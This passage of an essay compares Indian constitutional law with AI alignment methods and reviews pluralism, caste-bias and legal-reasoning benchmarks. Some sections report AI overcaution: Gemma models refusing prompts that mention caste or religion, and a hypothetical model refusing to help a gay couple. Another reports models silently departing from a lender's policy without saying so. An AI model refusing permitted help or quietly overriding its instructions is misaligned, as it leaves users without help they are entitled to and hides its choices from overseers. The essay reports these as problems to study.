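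An AI model can use the same approach. Suppose one rule lets a developer limit its assistant to cooking, and another requires every assistant to help users in danger. If a user writes that she has swallowed cleaning fluid, the assistant can give her the emergency number and immediate safety advice, then return to cooking, which leaves the developer's restriction almost entirely intact.

### Dissents and second chances

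Indian judges publish their dissents, and later judges sometimes adopt them. In 1976, during the Emergency, four of five Supreme Court judges held that people jailed without trial could not ask a court to free them. Justice H. R. Khanna dissented, and the government later passed him over for Chief Justice. In 2017 the Supreme Court overruled the decision and endorsed his view.

A party that loses in the Supreme Court can ask for a review under Article 137. The same judges usually decide the request on paper, looking for an obvious error, and they rarely find one. Since 2002, a party whose review fails has been able to file a "curative petition", which goes to the court's three most senior judges as well as those who decided the case. Opponents of the ban on gay sex lost their review in 2014, and their curative petitions were still pending when a new challenge succeeded in 2018.

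Judges have disagreed about whether a larger bench can also reopen a finished case. In 1988 the majority of a seven-judge bench withdrew a five-judge bench's order that had moved a politician's corruption trial to a High Court. Justice Venkatachaliah objected that a larger bench could not undo a final decision "merely on the strength of its numbers", as SCC Online records. He thought review was the only proper route. His position protects people who have already won, but it leaves the judges who made a mistake to correct it.

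### Delay, inconsistency and disobedience

The wait for the Sabarimala ruling has delayed other cases. In August 2026 the court decided to wait for the ruling before hearing a challenge to the Bodh Gaya Temple Act, which gives Hindus and Buddhists joint control of one of Buddhism's holiest sites. *Supreme Court To Hear Bodh Gaya Temple Act Challenge* (Jain, 2026) reported that the judges then expected the ruling by 6 October. By 1 October, Justice Nagarathna had become the first of the nine judges to start writing, according to Hindustan Times' *Justice Nagarathna first judge to start writing Sabarimala reference verdict* (2026). The others may write separately, and lower courts would then have to work out what a majority agreed on.

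Supreme Court benches of five or more judges heard about 100 cases a year in the 1960s but only about eight a year in a more recent decade, according to LiveLaw's *Bench Structure and Constitutional Adjudication*. With fewer large benches, conflicts between smaller benches can last longer. In 2014, three judges held that the government could lose its claim to land if it had not properly paid the owners. In February 2018, three other judges declared that ruling mistaken, and two weeks later a third bench asked High Courts to stop deciding such cases. Five judges settled the question in 2020.

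The legal scholar Nick Robinson calls India's Supreme Court "polyvocal" because each bench may interpret the law differently. The Wire reported that D. Y. Chandrachud, then Chief Justice, preferred the term "people-centric" and pointed out that judges from Maharashtra and West Bengal may sit together on a case from Haryana. That is a good argument for appointing judges from many regions, but a landowner's claim may still depend on which judges hear it.

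Even a clear ruling may have little effect. In 2017 the Supreme Court decided a long dispute over parishes in Kerala between two factions of the Malankara Church, a Christian community, but in late 2024 it was still ordering the losing faction to hand over six churches. Judges depend on state governments to carry out their orders, and a government may not want to send police against large crowds of worshippers. An AI company controls its own model, so it depends less on others to carry out a decision, but it still has to check that the model follows it.

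### Caputo's comparison of judging and alignment

Nicholas Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judging and AI alignment share a structure. A judge looks for a pattern in statutes and earlier decisions and extends it to new facts. If several extensions fit, she chooses among them by considering justice, policy or principle, and later judges use her reasons. A language model similarly extends patterns from its training data to a new prompt. Many answers would be plausible, and alignment training makes the model favour some of them based on values such as helpfulness and fairness.

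Both also have to deal with situations that nobody foresaw. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against vehicles in a park. It clearly covers cars, but its author may never have thought about a child's toy car. Hart wrote that rule-makers don't know what facts will arise and haven't decided what they would want if they did.

The comparison between judges and AI models is strongest on vague rules and weakest on authority. A precedent binds a judge because a court had the power to set it, whereas a sentence in the training data influences a model whether or not its writer had any authority. A court's decision also changes the law for the next case, while a model's answer to one user doesn't affect what it tells the next unless the company trains on that answer or stores it for later use.

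### Deciding from principles

Anthropic researchers introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. The "constitution" in this method is a list of principles in ordinary language. Suppose the training includes a request for a message telling relatives to shun a cousin whom the Bohra leader has expelled. The steps are roughly these:

1. The model drafts an answer, perhaps a harsh message that insults the cousin.
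2. The researchers show the model a principle, such as one against demeaning people, and have it criticise the draft.
3. The model rewrites the draft, perhaps as a short note saying that the family will not invite him.
4. The researchers train the model on many rewritten answers of this kind.
5. The model writes pairs of answers to further requests, and an AI system picks the answer in each pair that better follows a principle.
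6. The researchers use these choices to build a scoring system and train the model to produce answers that score well.

The revision happens during training, so the finished model does not necessarily check the principles before it replies. Caputo reports that the method needs far fewer human ratings than ordinary feedback training and that the resulting models are more likely to explain a refusal. The public can also read the principles, which is harder to do with thousands of separate ratings.

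The main weakness is that the meaning of each principle depends on the model's interpretation. Anthropic researchers found that a single instruction to do what is good for humanity worked surprisingly well. But more specific principles gave them finer control, and they warned that the model's interpretation would be "culture-bound". A model told to treat the cousin "fairly" will use whatever idea of fairness it learned, probably from people who know nothing about the Bohras.

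Caputo compares this method to the theory of Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher. Dworkin's ideal judge lists principles that might explain the earlier cases and discards those that fit badly. She then chooses the remaining principle that shows the law in its best moral light. A model's initial training on a large amount of text resembles the search for fit, and Constitutional AI resembles the moral choice. The resemblance is loose, because Dworkin's judge rejects any pattern that expresses no principle of justice, while AI companies train models on nearly all the text they can get.

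Dworkin also thought judges need principles for ranking other principles. He would usually give weight to majority opinion, but much less when a minority's basic rights are at stake. Caputo recommends adding similar priorities to AI constitutions. Without them, a model that has to respect both religious freedom and equality could favour the Bohra leader in one conversation and the cousin in the next.

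### Deciding from examples

Case-based alignment starts with decisions about particular cases. Researchers at the University of Washington, funded by OpenAI, took questions from an online legal advice forum and from existing case studies, and wrote several possible AI responses to each, ranging from a refusal to a specific answer. Legal experts said which responses they preferred and which facts would change their minds, such as a user's age. A language model then produced new versions of each case with those facts changed, and members of the public judged the responses. The researchers want a model to compare each new request with this collection, much as a lawyer looks for precedents.

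A small collection on expelled members might look like this:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| A family wants to tell an expelled cousin that he is not invited to dinner | Help, without insults |
| A grocer wants a notice refusing to serve him | Decline |
| A cemetery committee wants a letter refusing to bury him | Decline |

Suppose a community trust asks for a letter refusing to rent its wedding hall to the cousin's daughter. The hall is private, like the family's dinner, but it serves many people, like the grocer's shop. The answer may depend on whether she can rent another hall nearby, a factor not mentioned in any of the three earlier decisions.

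The theory behind this method comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He thinks lawyers do best when they reason from case to case with narrow principles and avoid grand theories. He gives the example of *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise a woman against her will. Justice Holmes compared this to compulsory vaccination, but Sunstein argues that Holmes really relied on a broad idea of public welfare and never tested it against narrower principles.

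Sunstein accepts that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so a judge needs some idea of which similarities matter. He later conceded that this requires broader principles. In the Washington project, experts chose the facts to vary. If none of them had thought about burial, the collection might never have included the cemetery. Caputo would let the public choose principles first, have a model generate difficult cases from them, and then ask people to decide those cases. This seems sensible, but the researchers had not yet used the method to train a model when he described it. He has since begun working with them, so he is not a neutral judge of its prospects.

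Indian judges use both approaches. Justice Chandrachud's anti-exclusion principle in the Sabarimala case is close to Dworkin's approach, while comparing a new temple dispute with Devaru is closer to Sunstein's.

### Agreeing on the answer but not the reason

Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people accept a result without agreeing on the deeper principle behind it. In Caputo's example, people may agree that online services should treat children differently from adults without agreeing on why.

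Three people could reach such an agreement about the cemetery's letter. A devout Bohra thinks only God can judge the dead. A reformer thinks the leader should have no power to expel anyone. A lawyer points out that the family has nowhere else to bury him. All three would have the assistant decline, though the first two disagree about whether the community may expel people at all. The company can adopt their answer on burial without settling that disagreement.

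Caputo suggests finding these agreements by showing the same case to people who chose different principles. Suppose that 88 of 100 people who put religious freedom first would have the assistant decline the cemetery's letter, as would 95 of 100 who put equality first. The company then has a result that both groups accept. If the figures for the wedding hall are 30 and 80, the groups disagree, and averaging the figures would hide that.

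Agreement on a result alone gives little guidance for the next case, as happened with the ruling on instant triple talaq. A company should therefore record each person's reasons along with the result. It should also check who took part, since a panel that includes no one expelled from their community might agree too easily.

### Using the law itself

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, set out a broader programme in January 2026. They propose using law in three ways:

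- **Rules:** A model would follow laws that would apply to a person doing the same task. For example, a model that builds a website would respect copyright.
- **Methods:** A model would interpret vague instructions as lawyers do. If its instructions say "respect privacy" and a user wants to unmask an anonymous account, it would consider similar cases and the purpose of the instruction.
- **Structures:** Developers would borrow legal relationships. An assistant that handles money would stay within the authority its user gave it, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when unsure, like a human agent.

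They favour law partly because disputes have tested it in detail and legislatures can update it. But they call legal alignment only a "lower bound" on good conduct, because law does not address many moral questions. Strict obedience can also do harm, for example if a self-driving car refuses to speed in a medical emergency. A model might follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose, and developers might train it to pass legal tests without making it more law-abiding. Laws written for people may also fail to cover harms that arise only when millions of AI agents act at once.

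Unjust laws are a harder problem. Kolt and colleagues say a well-aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less certain about laws that merely reflect inequality, because a model that chooses which laws to follow could weaken the rule of law. They mention international human rights as one possible standard.

In 2015, three years before the Supreme Court ended India's ban on gay sex, a model that treated Indian law as its standard might have refused to help two men plan a life together. A model could instead have warned the men of the legal risk without helping anyone report or punish them.

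### The problem of authority

Kolt and colleagues also favour law because of who makes it. At least in democracies, they argue, legislatures and courts work in public and answer to the people they govern, while AI companies write their own rules with little outside scrutiny. This difference in accountability is the largest objection to using India as a model. A company could copy India's fundamental rights, benches and published dissents, but it would still be a private business writing its own rules.

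India's constitution also had imperfect democratic origins. Provincial legislators elected most of the Constituent Assembly in 1946, and only a minority of adults could vote for those legislators. But the Assembly met for nearly three years and considered more than 2,000 amendments. Since 1951–52, all adult citizens have been able to vote for the Parliament that can amend the constitution.

Senior judges, rather than voters, choose India's new judges. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a constitutional amendment that would have given the law minister a part in the selection. The judges' authority therefore depends heavily on the limits they work under. They must hear both sides and give reasons, and Parliament can change most of the laws they interpret. An AI company cannot easily hold elections, but it could accept similar limits.

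### Three replies on behalf of the companies

One reply is that users can leave, which is a good answer if rival companies have different rules and the person affected chose the product. It is much weaker when a few firms serve most users. If three firms serve 90 per cent of users and all their models refuse to discuss the Bohra leader's power, a user who switches between them will still get a refusal, and the smaller products may handle Gujarati badly. Downloadable models are another way out, but mostly for people with the skill and equipment to run them. The cousin's family cannot leave the cemetery's assistant, because the committee chose it.

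The companies can also argue that advice is not coercion. A user can ignore a chatbot but not a court order, so a company needs far less authority to explain a verse than a judge needs to take away a house. The difference shrinks when an assistant controls a burial register or screens job applications, or when a government uses it to deal with citizens.

Even advice that users can ignore has large effects when one firm gives most of it. Suppose 200,000 divorced women ask AI assistants about maintenance in a year, and a vague answer discourages 5 per cent of those who read it from applying. If they all use one assistant that gives the vague answer, 10,000 women are discouraged, compared with 200 if they are spread evenly over fifty assistants and only one gives it.

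The third reply is that companies publish their rules. This helps more in a concentrated market, where a critic can learn the rules for most users by reading three documents. But publication does not give those users any power. The British published the Penal Code of 1860, but Indians had no vote on it. Kolt and colleagues add that outsiders often can't see the exact rules and instructions a company uses in its products. They want companies to disclose these, with trade secrets removed if necessary.

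Letting the public vote on the rules would help only partly. Anthropic asked about 1,000 people to propose and vote on principles and turned the results into a 75-principle constitution. A model trained on it performed about as well as one trained on the company's own constitution and showed less bias. But the principles came from the majority. Caputo points out that the constitution left out the views of a smaller group, which disagreed about matters such as whether AI should put marginalised communities first. Bohras and Parsis would lose almost any vote of this kind, which is one reason India's constitution gives minorities rights they can enforce in court.

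### What would narrow the gap

An AI company could make its authority easier to accept by giving reasons, hearing appeals, publishing its decisions and submitting to outside review. As an illustration, suppose the cemetery's assistant tells the cousin's family that it cannot register his burial.

The assistant should say which rule it applied, whether the committee or the AI company wrote it, and which facts mattered. This lets the family correct a mistake, such as a record that confuses the cousin with another man. But Kolt and colleagues warn that a model's explanation often doesn't give the real reasons for its output. A human reviewer should therefore examine the result afresh, not just check whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

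The family should be able to appeal even though the committee is the company's customer. A burial cannot wait for a full hearing, so a person should give a provisional answer within hours, and a panel of three could then decide the case within 30 days. The company could not hold a hearing for every complaint. If 10,000 people appeal in a month and their cases raise 40 different questions, the panels could decide 40 test cases and the company could apply the results to the rest.

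The company should publish the facts, rules, reasons and any dissent in each decision, with names removed. Later panels would follow the decision unless they explained in writing why they thought it was wrong, as Justice Trivedi wanted her colleagues to do. A panel that disagreed would then send the question to a panel of seven, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days, so that a conflict could not last two years as it did in the land cases. The company could add the decisions to its training examples and show them to developers before they write their own rules.

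Outside review matters most when the company itself is a party to the dispute. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has an Oversight Board that publishes reasoned decisions on individual posts. Meta has agreed to obey those decisions, but it can reject the Board's advice on its general rules. In April 2025 the Board complained that Meta had announced major changes to those rules hastily. An AI company could give a similar body the power to suspend a rule that conflicts with the company's published commitments. Outsiders should choose some of the members. The company should also pay for the body several years in advance, so that it can't cut the budget after losing a case.

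A company can abolish a review body it created. India's judges could strike down the 42nd Amendment's limits on their power because that power came from the constitution, not from Parliament. An AI review body would likewise need authority that the company could not revoke, most likely from a statute.

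## Testing whether an AI system treats conflicting values as designed

An outside body can read an AI company's rules, but it must test the model to learn whether it follows them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that recent models can carry out parts of a layered design. Developers can train a model to give more perspectives or to match survey answers more closely, and a written policy sometimes changes how a model decides. However, a small change in wording can reverse a decision, and a model with a good average score can still make large errors about a minority.

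### Measuring the range of views

OvertonBench is a test of Overton pluralism, which means giving the range of reasonable answers. To build it, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people in the United States. Each person took three of 60 questions on politics and values, wrote down a view, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented it. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike. A model's answer covered a group's viewpoint if the group gave it an average rating of at least 4. The score for a question is then

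coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found

A question on gun control produced six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33, even if about two-thirds of participants held one of those two. A second version of the score, which weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters, would be about 0.66 for that answer. The unweighted version is better for testing how a model treats small communities, because leaving out a view that 1 per cent of people hold barely changes the weighted score.

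The eight models averaged 0.39 out of 1. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight covered it raised the score only to 0.69. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. Human judges tended to see models that covered more viewpoints as more politically slanted. This pattern is weak because the comparison included only seven models, but it may arise because a bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out most of what people believe.

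Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had a language model predict them. Its predictions ranked the tested models in nearly the same order as the human ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking such automated judges against people, especially on perspectives the judge may not represent well. For example, a model trained on little text about Gond custom would be a poor substitute for Gond raters.

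### Training a model to give several perspectives

In February 2026, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, tried to train this ability into small models. They started from a dataset of 218,000 social situations, each with perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and made sure that each situation had at least five distinct perspectives. The training then repeated these steps:

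1. The model writes several answers to the same situation.
2. A program compares the perspectives in each answer with the reference list and matches each item on the list at most once.
3. The answer earns up to 1.5 points for covering the list, up to 0.3 for not repeating itself and up to 0.2 for its format.
4. Training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely in future.

The table compares the trained model with several baselines. The first score is an automated estimate, out of 100, of how fully an answer expresses the reference perspectives. The second comes from an automated version of OvertonBench, so it is not directly comparable with the human scores above.

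| Model | Researchers' own test | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, not asked for them | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism, which combines specialised models | 39.2 | 0.389 |

Training improved the small model's results on both tests, but it beat the much larger GPT-5.4 only on the test that resembled its training data. This suggests that part of the gain came from learning what the reference lists look like. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may favour the values of majority groups, and a model gets no credit for a view that the list leaves out.

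When the researchers removed the reward for avoiding repetition from the training, the answers kept getting longer, because a longer answer had more chances to match something on the list. A company that rewarded its model only for the number of perspectives could end up with padded answers.

Models can also cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found this by comparing models' answers with what people had written in open discussions. A father who says that sons should inherit more than daughters might therefore hear fewer objections than one who doesn't, even though he would benefit more from hearing them.

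### Matching a population's answers

Distributional pluralism, giving answers in the proportions in which a population holds them, is easier to measure because surveys supply the target. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on questions from Pew's surveys of Americans, keeping 15 per cent of the dataset's 1,506 questions for the final test. Jo measured error by how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, for the model's distribution of answers to match the public's.

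Training reduced the average error on questions the model had not seen from 0.22 to 0.13. A simple baseline that adjusted only the randomness of the model's answers reached 0.17. Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. Nearly every combination improved, and training on politics helped a great deal with questions about trust in institutions, probably because people's opinions on the two topics tend to be correlated.

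The side effects were harder to predict. Training on the survey lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* raised that score, but the model then cut off about one in three short stories and told jokes without punchlines. A larger model might not have the same problems, but a company that trains its model to reflect a community's opinions should check that the model still performs well on other tasks.

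### A misleading average

Jo's target was the American public as a whole, and a match with a whole population can be useless to the communities within it. Suppose community A makes up 60 per cent of a population and favours a rule by 70 to 30. Community B makes up the other 40 per cent and opposes it by 80 to 20. A model that answers "yes" half the time would score as follows:

| | Share of population | In favour | Model's answer | Error in points |
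|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community A | 60% | 70% | 50% | 20 too low |
| Community B | 40% | 20% | 50% | 30 too high |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The whole population splits evenly because 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. The model matches that figure because its two errors cancel, since 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 30 = 0. If the company averages the sizes of the errors and ignores their direction, it gets 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 points. It should publish both that average and the error for the worst-served community, which is 30 points, because the average can hide a large error about a small community. If B were only 1 per cent of the population, a 50-point error about it would move the average by half a point.

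Even scoring each community separately can fail to detect that a model leaves out a minority opinion. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent among three answers. A model that gives those answers 70, 30 and 0 per cent of the time shifts only 10 percentage points from one answer to another, but it never gives the answer that a tenth of the group supports.

Average ratings can hide a minority's view in the same way, as in the earlier example about marrying a cousin. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead looks at approval within each opposing group, which would reveal the minority's disagreement.

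### Similar accuracy, different policies

A hospital or bank that uses a model wants it to apply the organisation's own policy. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) tested in May 2026 whether models do this. The study estimated statistically how much weight each fact in a case carried in an organisation's past decisions and in each model's decisions on the same cases. It then compared the two sets of weights on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

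In 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, ten models' agreement with the court's weights ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also predicted its decisions better. Telling models which facts the court had treated as important improved agreement for some that started far off, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which gained 0.68.

Results were much worse for German consumer loans. Five models judged 600 applicants, half of them good risks, and were right between 44 and 54 per cent of the time. Yet DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 per cent of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 per cent. On an evenly split sample, a model that guesses will be right about half the time however many people it approves. The lender's choice of model would matter a great deal to an applicant, but the accuracy figures don't show this difference.

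The models also adopted only part of the lender's policy. After Weller and Barkett described it, the average weight on an applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. The weight on being a foreign worker fell in four of the five models, although the lender's past decisions had relied on it. Training against discrimination may have caused this, or the models may be bad at following an unfamiliar policy, and the researchers could not tell which.

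If a floor was the cause, it took effect without any notice to the user. A lender that asks a model to count nationality against applicants should get an explicit refusal, so that the lender knows its policy is unacceptable. Asking the model for its reasons may not help a tester. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 57 per cent of cases, which did not match the weights that the researchers estimated from its decisions.

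### Decisions that depend on wording

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, make a more basic objection to the whole project. They argue that AI agents, systems that take actions for people, don't yet behave consistently enough to follow any set of values. Whatever values a company chooses, they think an agent should meet four conditions:

- **Stability:** Rewording a situation without changing its morally relevant facts does not change the decision.
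- **Monotonicity:** As the stakes rise, the decision may change, but it does not swing back and forth.
- **Decisiveness:** The agent does not act on half of its attempts and hold back on the other half in the same situation.
- **Pareto viability:** If everyone involved prefers one option and the rules allow it, the agent chooses it.

The researchers tested nine models in three invented jobs: monitoring a chemical leak, deciding whether to sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and answering a question about a financial company's use of data. Each situation came in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and some versions had a clearly correct answer. Each model made 10,500 decisions. At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action 99 percentage points more often under one wording than under another. Eight of the nine models had a gap between wordings of more than 50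 points in at least one case, and none met all four conditions in all three jobs.

Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Four models scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on the chemical leak, so consistent behaviour is possible in some settings. The researchers also designed the main dilemmas to have two defensible answers, whereas a company's rulebook would often specify which one to choose. They used three scripted situations, and newer models have since appeared.

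Clear instructions did not always solve the problem. In the data job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a customer specific details even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Exemptions would also be arbitrary if a system's decisions changed with the wording of a request. A nurse might get her Saturdays off if she wrote that she "keeps the Sabbath" but not if she wrote that she "can't work Saturdays for religious reasons". A company should therefore test every important decision in several wordings, for each product it sells.

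### Tests on caste and religion in India

The clearest recent test of caste bias, *Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026), concerns arranged marriage. The researchers took real profiles from the matrimonial site Shaadi.com and changed only the caste and income. They told models from five families, including GPT, Gemini and the Indian BharatGPT, to judge each profile as a bride or groom of a stated caste would. The models rated social acceptance, marital stability and cultural compatibility out of 10. Matches within a caste scored up to about 30 per cent higher than matches between castes. Scores fell as the distance between the two castes grew, and Dalit candidates received an additional penalty.

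It is unclear how much of this is an error. Naik and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which only about 5 per cent of marriages crossed caste lines, so a low social acceptance rating for an inter-caste match may describe Indian society accurately. But a matchmaking service that used the ratings to decide whom a user meets would discriminate by caste, even if the ratings were accurate. A good test should therefore put the questions "How might our families react?" and "Whom should I meet?" to the system separately, and check that caste affects only the first answer unless the user asks otherwise.

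*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) compared the castes and religions in LLM-generated stories about Indian rituals with their shares of the population. Dominant castes were overrepresented, and prompts for more diversity did not correct this, so instructions alone may not make a model inclusive.

Some bias scores are hard to interpret. *IndiCASA* (2025) gave Gemma-3 1B the lowest bias scores overall, but it also reported that Gemma models often refused prompts that mentioned caste or religion. A refusal repeats no stereotype, but it fails a Dalit user who wants help with a discrimination complaint. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), which proposes a way to align models with India's constitution, has test data on six religions and 136 caste groups. It hides the religion or caste in a news passage and counts every correct guess by the model as bias. But a careful reader could often guess correctly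 too, for example from a festival the passage mentions.

Models can also infer identity when nobody states it. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) used members of Parliament from seats reserved for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified 98.8 per cent of the Scheduled Caste members and all of the Scheduled Tribe members. The model may have recognised these public figures, and accuracy depends on whether names in a region reveal caste. Even so, a tester cannot assume that deleting the word "Dalit" or "Muslim" from a request hides the user's identity.

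### Tests on Indian and Islamic law

*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, October 2025) tested models on India's public legal exams. The best models passed the objective papers and often matched the top human scorers. On long written answers, none beat the best human candidate, and the lawyers who graded the answers found problems with citations, procedure and style. *BhashaBench V1* (2025), which covers Indian law, farming, finance and traditional medicine, is also based on professional exams, and its researchers warn that this may favour formal education over knowledge from experience. General exams like these provide little evidence of how models handle family law.

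Researchers have studied Islamic inheritance in more detail, though in Arabic and outside Indian law. *MAWARITH* (2026) contains 12,500 problems and scores each stage of the reasoning, which shows whether a model misidentified the heirs or only miscalculated their shares. *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (AlDahoul, 2025) had three models vote on each case and reached up to 92.7 per cent accuracy, which would still give about one family in fourteen the wrong answer. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) also tests whether a model can distinguish the views of jurists who disagreed, such as Abu Hanifa and his student Muhammad on when a guarantor must pay a debt.

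An Indian version would need facts that these tests leave out, such as whether the parents married under the Special Marriage Act or owned farmland. It would also need recent statutes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) raises the possibility that models follow old judgments over a newer law because their training data contains many more of the judgments. Models might overlook Uttarakhand's civil code for this reason, since it took effect in 2025 and people have written about Hindu and Muslim personal law for centuries.

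### A test plan for each layer

None of these experiments tests a whole layered design. The plan below is an illustration that uses cases from earlier sections.

| Layer | Test | Failure | What a pass cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floors | Ask for a notice barring Dalits from a well under every setting | The model writes a usable notice, or refuses to translate one for a police complaint | That no untested wording would work |
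| Permitted settings | Ask a contested question with and without a community's perspective | The answer changes only in tone, or becomes a caricature | That the company's evidence about the community is right |
| Exemptions | Send the same request and change only the religion | One faith gets more approvals or has to give more proof | That the rule is fair, since refusing everyone would pass |
| Leaving a group setting | Turn the setting off for one question | The same answer comes back, or the group learns of the switch | That members know about the switch and can use it safely |
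| Facts | Change the user's opinion and the setting, but not the case | The legal shares change | That the answer key is right |

**Floors.** The tester could combine four developer settings, five religious or political perspectives, five languages and ten wordings, including disguised ones such as "only residents of the upper street". That makes 1,000 versions, or 3,000 attempts if each is tried three times. If none produces a notice, the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, provided the attempts resemble real requests. If 100,000 people asked for such notices, up to 100 might get one.

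**Permitted settings.** A changed answer is not necessarily a better one. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring whether a setting brings the model closer to what the group's members say:

improvement = error without the setting − error with it

In the earlier example, 70 per cent of community A favours the rule and the model answers yes 50 per cent of the time, an error of 20 points. If the setting for A raises the model's rate to 65 per cent, the error falls to 5 points and the improvement is 15. If the setting raises the rate to 95 per cent, the model overshoots, so the error grows to 25 points and the improvement is −5. The tester should also include questions on which communities agree, where the setting should change almost nothing.

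A request for a religious exemption has to make sense for every faith in the test. Changing "Adventist" to "Muslim" in a request for Saturdays off would also make the request unusual, and the model might reasonably ask about it. A request for one day off for a major festival, with a month's notice, would work better. The tester should leave out names in one round and, in another, change only the names and mention no religion, because a name can reveal the user's faith.

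Suppose a hospital's AI assistant approves 180 of 200 exemption requests from Hindu staff and 156 of 200 from Muslim staff. The gap is 12 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 requests from each group, the margin would be about 22 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. Even equal approval rates would not show that the hospital treats its staff fairly, because it might already close its clinics for Diwali, which would leave Hindu nurses needing fewer exemptions.

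To test whether a user can leave a group setting, a tester could pose as a divorced woman using the mosque federation's assistant and ask in English, Hindi and Urdu what a court would order. The answer should mention that a magistrate can award support after the waiting period, even if the federation has told the assistant to discuss only religious law. The religious setting should still apply when she next asks about prayer. The tester also needs access to the company's records, because the conversation won't show whether the federation received a notice.

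The tester can check whether the model states the law consistently to users with different values, using the earlier example of the man who left 2,880,000 rupees. If he was a Hanafi Muslim in a state without a common code, his widow's share is 360,000 rupees, whether the son calls the rule sacred or unjust and whichever perspective he has chosen. If the family lives in Uttarakhand, the correct figure is 720,000, and a model that still gives 360,000 is probably relying on the older law. Some questions have no settled answer. If a tribe can prove a custom that only sons inherit, it is uncertain whether a daughter has a claim, so the tester should fail a model that confidently answers either way.
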